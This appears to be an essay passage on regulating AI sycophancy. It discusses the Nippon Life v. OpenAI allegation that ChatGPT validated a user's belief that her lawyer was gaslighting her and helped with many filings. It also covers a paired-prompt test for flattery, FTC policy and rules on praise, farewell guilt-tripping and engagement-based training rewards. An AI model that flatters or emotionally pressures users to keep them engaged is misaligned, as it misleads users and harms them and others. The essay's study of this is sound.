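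Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* examines *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case in which flattery allegedly hurt someone other than the user. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer. When her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it, she showed his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She dismissed her lawyers, and according to Nippon, ChatGPT helped her with dozens of court filings that the company had to deal with. Nippon alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users talking so OpenAI could collect training data.

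The essay proposes a way to prove the defect without proving motive. A tester gives the assistant the same letter twice, changing only whether the user seems to hope that the lawyer is wrong, and the assessment should stay the same. The tester then changes a fact that matters, such as whether the client signed the release, and the assessment should change. An assistant fails if it agrees with everyone or contradicts everyone. But the essay ends by saying that ChatGPT let Dela Torre's wishes dictate its answer "by design", and it cites no court finding for that. A test could show that an assistant changes its answers to suit users, but not that anyone designed it to do so.

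The same essay suggests that flattery might count as deception under federal law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on companies that steer a model towards objectives the user didn't ask for. The Commission thinks that doing this without telling the user can be deceptive. An engagement target looks like such an objective, but the statement doesn't mention engagement or sycophancy, so the link to flattery is the essay's inference.

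### Evasion, kindness and free speech

Flat rules are attractive mainly because people can follow them without guessing whether a court will later find their motives corrupt. For example, an engineer can check before a launch whether return visits affect a model's training reward. Regulators also don't have to argue about whether a team kept a friendlier model out of kindness or ambition, which the team itself may not know.

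A rule is also easier to get round when people know exactly what it says. The 1883 Act banned paid transport and the use of carriages kept for hire, but a rich supporter could still lend his own carriage. Similarly, a provider forbidden to train on return visits could instead train on a satisfaction score that predicts them. Lawmakers could ban every signal that predicts return visits, but good advice presumably predicts them too, so the ban could also stop providers from training on measures of good advice.

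Broad rules can also stop harmless behaviour. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a business that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty may come under Washington's companion law. Gluck expects that some companies will find it simplest to give every user the hourly reminders meant for minors. A company unsure what "excessive praise" means might similarly stop its chatbot from ever praising a child. Children whose work deserved praise would then get none, and the company would have no reason to care, because the law penalises only excessive praise.

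In the United States, providers will also argue that a rule about praise or farewells violates the First Amendment, because it restricts what an assistant may say. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, in a suit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that it is.

Rules about training rewards seem safer, because they restrict how a company builds a product without restricting what the assistant can say. Parliament similarly regulated who paid for banners but not what was written on them. That distinction may not protect such rules in America, where the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in 1976 because it considered them limits on speech.

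These objections are weakest against a ban on guilt and pleading when a user says goodbye. Anyone can test for such appeals, companies have few innocent reasons to use them, and the exception for users in danger is easy to state. It is also reasonable to ban the use of return visits in training, but that depends on inspectors with access to the company's internal workings. Unearned praise is the hardest to regulate this way, because compliments can't be capped at a fixed amount like threepence per elector, and somebody still has to judge how much praise the work deserved.
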